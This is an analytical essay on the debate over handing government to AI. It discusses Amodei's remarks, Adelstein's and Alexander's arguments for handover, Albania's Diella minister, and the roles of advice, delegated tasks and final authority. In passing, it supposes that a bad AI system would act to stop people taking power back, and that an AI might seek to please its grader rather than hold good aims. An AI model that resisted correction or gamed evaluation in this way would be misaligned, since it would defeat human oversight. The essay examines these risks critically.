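Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he compares the question with old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided things more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposes letting AI govern, but has mixed views on letting it finish particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

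Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion in *Being Against Handoverism*. He says Amodei's denial matches every public statement by Amodei that he knows of, and that the closest thing to a counterexample he found was a slide from a 2023 company presentation.

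Amodei has made statements that support both sides. In a February interview with the New York Times, he said people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", which fits his distinction between tasks and government. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits it less well. Mills reports that it sketches a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Distributing a society's resources is much of what a government does. But Amodei offered this as one possibility, and he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

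Commercial rivalry makes all these statements harder to weigh. Anthropic had listed its shares only a week before, and Mowshowitz suspects that much of the criticism came from OpenAI. In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei complained that his rivals repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. In public, Amodei, Wang and Altman all reject handover, and the open arguments for it come mostly from writers.

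### From better decisions to authority

One of those writers is the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo reads him as favouring a version of handover that he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the aims they intended, Alexander would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests simply asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

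The case for handover needs three premises:

1. AI systems would make better decisions than human governments.
2. People could verify this before giving them power.
3. Making good decisions is what government is for.

Supporters often cite self-driving cars. If statistics show that a computer drives more safely than people do, they argue, it is irrational to insist on driving, and the same should hold for disease or disaster prevention. But everyone agrees on what a safer car is, safety can be measured in deaths per mile, and the passenger still chooses where to go. A government also has to choose its goals, such as how much growth to give up for cleaner rivers, and statistics like deaths per mile can't settle those choices.

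Teslo doubts the second premise and asks how anyone could ever determine that an AI was benevolent. Alexander requires that "we" be satisfied, but a laboratory's safety team might be satisfied long before the citizens of Peru were. Adelstein, who is more hopeful, guesses that people will be able to tell fairly soon after advanced AI arrives whether they have solved alignment, and he would hand over power gradually as the evidence improves. His proposal depends heavily on that guess, and it is hard to tell a good motive from a wish to please the grader.

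The third premise treats government as a service provider, like a water company. Most people don't want to run their own waterworks, and they judge the company by whether the water is clean and cheap. The comparison has some force because bad government kills people, and the right to vote is little comfort to someone dying in an avoidable famine. But it also has a consequence that supporters of handover may not want, because customers can replace a service provider or complain to a regulator who can. If nobody could replace a water company, it would have little reason other than its own good character to keep the water clean.

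### Consent and self-government

Many people think it matters who makes a decision, as well as how good the decision is. A wise friend might choose your career better than you would, but that doesn't give the friend a right to choose it. Teslo can't see how most of humanity would get to consent to handover, or what democracy would mean afterwards. People might live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation.

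OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* takes a similar position. One of its principles is that human institutions should keep the primary role in directing world affairs. Another is that people should keep their autonomy in using AI even if this sometimes means less security or economic growth. The second principle accepts worse results for the sake of self-government, which the third premise rules out.

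The journalist Garrison Lovely applies the point about consent to the whole industry. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), he writes that companies are racing to replace people with machines and that "no one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." On this view, a company can't answer the objection just by promising to keep people in charge of the finished product.

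Adelstein replies that voting may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions. He also points out that citizens already let representatives decide most things, and that few people object to children being denied the vote. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. He might add that a career mostly affects the person who has it, while voters decide matters that affect many others.

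None of these comparisons accounts for how long the authority lasts. Voters can dismiss a representative at the next election, children grow up, and a patient can refuse the treatment that the experts developed. Adelstein also compares handing power to AI with handing it to future generations, as every society eventually does. But each generation ages and gives way to the next, while an AI government could stay in power indefinitely.

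Adelstein also thinks that refusing handover could disenfranchise far more beings than it protects. He expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital minds, perhaps billions for every human. If so, a society run by people would leave almost everyone without a vote. One way he would carry out handover is to grant these minds political rights. They would then come to make nearly all decisions because there would be so many of them.

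Whether any digital mind will be sentient is an open question, though Adelstein argues that the possible numbers matter even if the chance is small. Giving AIs the vote also raises a practical problem, because they can be copied. If a country with 10 million human voters gave a vote to every running copy of a qualifying AI, a company could outvote all the humans by starting 11 million copies of its own model. Rules could limit copying or give copies a shared vote, but someone would have to write those rules, and control over them would be very valuable. A society could also protect digital minds from suffering without putting them in charge, as animal welfare laws protect cattle. Adelstein doubts that people would do this, and the way they treat cattle gives his view some support.

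He proposes a compromise in which people would keep control of the solar system and a large share of the universe's resources, while AI systems directed the rest towards moral ends. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so he thinks they would get most of what they want. The compromise would be hard to enforce, because once one party held nearly all the resources, the other would depend on its continued goodwill, and a treaty would add very little protection.

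### A mistake that nobody can undo

Handover would give the AI system lasting authority, so a mistake in judging it could last too. In an invented example, a human government produces 100 units of well-being a year. An AI government would produce 120 if it is as good as it seems and 20 if it isn't, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it isn't. The table gives average totals over 50 years.

| Choice | Average total |
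|---|---|
| Keep human government | 5,000 |
| Hand over permanently now | 5,500 |
| Spend ten years on tests and repairs that cut the chance of a bad system to 1 per cent, then hand over permanently | 5,760 |
| Hand over now, and take power back after a year if the system is bad | 5,892 |

Waiting is better on average than permanent handover, even though it gives up ten years of improved government. It remains better as long as the extra testing brings the chance of a bad system below 7.5 per cent. Someone who looked only at the first two rows would choose permanent handover, because it beats human government on average.

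The last row is the most attractive option, but it may not be available. A bad system would have reasons to prevent people from taking power back, and the more capable it was, the more likely it would be to succeed. The option is available only if people keep the means to enforce it, such as control over the computers and the police, in which case they have not handed over final authority.

Delay has dangers too. Adelstein expects rapid technological progress to force many hard decisions, some of which will have to be made faster than any person can make them. He also fears that human governments will make lasting mistakes, such as spreading factory farming through space. In the example, if people had more than about a 5 per cent chance of ruining everything during the ten years of testing, it would be better to hand over control at once. Adelstein and his critics disagree partly about how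 large that chance is, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

### Is there another plan?

Some people accept all these objections and still expect handover, because they see no stable alternative. Mowshowitz dislikes the idea, but thinks every other approach he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or would soon fail. He describes a proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak for people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping trustworthy systems ahead of untrustworthy ones. The proposal would need a limit on the pace of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

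Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, on why good intentions may not be enough. Roon writes that trading with "the future of the machine world" has for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to it. A firm that keeps people involved in every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a ministry or an army could face the same pressure. Control could therefore pass to machines without anyone voting for it or even wanting it.

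Ball thinks believers in the silent consensus have overestimated how fast this happens. He argues that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence about speed but weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, since a slow change can still run to completion. The Harvard Crimson reports that Ball admits he could be wrong, and that he said many basic tenets of liberalism "may well have to go out the window" if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones.

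It is uncertain how many people in the field favour handover. Williams cites an estimate of 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community from Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet as minister of state for artificial intelligence and promised that it would make public tenders "100% free of corruption". In a tender, companies bid for a government contract, which bribed officials can steer to a favoured bidder. A program has no bank account and no relatives to favour, so the case looks ideal for the argument that machines would govern better because they want less.

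Diella began as a chatbot. In January 2025, Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) introduced it on the government's website for public services, where it told people which service they needed. By the middle of the year it had helped them obtain more than 36,000 documents, though the website's existing software produced them. A later version added a voice and an animated woman in traditional dress. The government gave Diella its title first and planned to move responsibility for tenders to it gradually.

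People controlled Diella at every level. The language models came from OpenAI through Microsoft, and AKSHI, which reports directly to the prime minister's office, wrote the scripts that guided Diella's answers. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. When Rama showed parliament a video speech by Diella, opposition members protested so loudly that the session ended after 25 minutes, without the usual debate on the new government's programme. Their leader called Diella a façade for the government's thefts.

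The accusations have since grown. In January, Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. In September, Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reported that the minister created to fight corruption had become entangled in a scandal over tenders. Rama still defends Diella. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the United Nations General Assembly the same month that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, a claim that is harder to check than a promise of tenders entirely free of corruption.

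None of these accusations requires the program itself to have been greedy. A perfectly impartial machine can still produce a crooked result if a crooked official sets its rules. In an invented tender, two firms offer to build the same school:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | €1 million | €1.25 million |
| Points for price | 100 | 80 |
| Points for experience | 60 | 100 |
| Total if price counts for 70 per cent | **88** | 86 |
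| Total if price counts for 60 per cent | 84 | **88** |

The machine adds up the points correctly and without bias both times. But an official who prefers Firm B only has to change the weights before the contest opens, and the public then pays €250,000 more for its school. The machine's reputation for honesty may even make the change harder to challenge.

Diella was a chatbot with a minister's title, so it is a poor test of what a superintelligent government would do. It does show that a decision isn't impartial just because the machine making it has no vested interests. To find out whether software like this reduces corruption, Albania could publish the rules for each tender before bidding opens, record every change and who made it, and let outsiders compare prices and the number of bidders before and after the software was introduced. An honest human official with the same rules and records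 might do just as well.

### Advice, delegated tasks and final authority

Much of the quarrel over Amodei's remarks came from using the word "decisions" for very different kinds of power. A country could give AI any of three roles in managing its flood defences.

| Role | Example | Who has the last word | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Comparing two plans for a sea wall | An official, who can ignore it | Accurate beliefs, and honesty about how sure it is |
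| Delegated task | Running the pumps during a storm | People, who set the limits and can stop it | Reliable action as well, and respect for its limits even when breaking them would get better results |
| Final authority | Deciding which towns to protect and which to abandon | The system | Good aims as well, which respond to moral reasons and stay good when nobody can correct it |

An adviser's motives matter much more when checking the advice is slow or impossible, as with advice about which of two wars to avoid. By contrast, a mathematician who can verify a proof line by line needn't care why an AI produced it.

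Delegated tasks vary just as widely in how much virtue they demand. If an AI system sets the wrong temperature in an office, someone will change it back. Amodei has said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first. Choosing whom to shoot is a delegated task because people set the weapon's limits, but killing can't be undone, so the task needs almost as much moral judgement as final authority does. How much virtue a role demands depends on how much harm the system could do before someone stopped it, whatever the role is called.

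The same problem arises inside AI companies. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, and that each version speeds up the development of the next. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models entirely on its own, but The Straits Times notes that he did not say what the limit should be. Apollo Research wants companies to report regularly to governments on how much of this work they have automated, according to Mowshowitz. Such reports would at least show how close a company was to any limit governments set.

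An AI that only gives advice can also gain authority without any change in the law. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run them will be too complicated. An official who has to approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so in practice the AI makes the decisions even though the official formally has the last word.

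An auditor could test whether officials have handed their decisions over to an AI by slipping some wrong recommendations in among its real ones. If the officials catch most of the wrong ones, the AI is still an adviser. If they approve nearly all of them, the AI is making the decisions and needs the virtues of a ruler.
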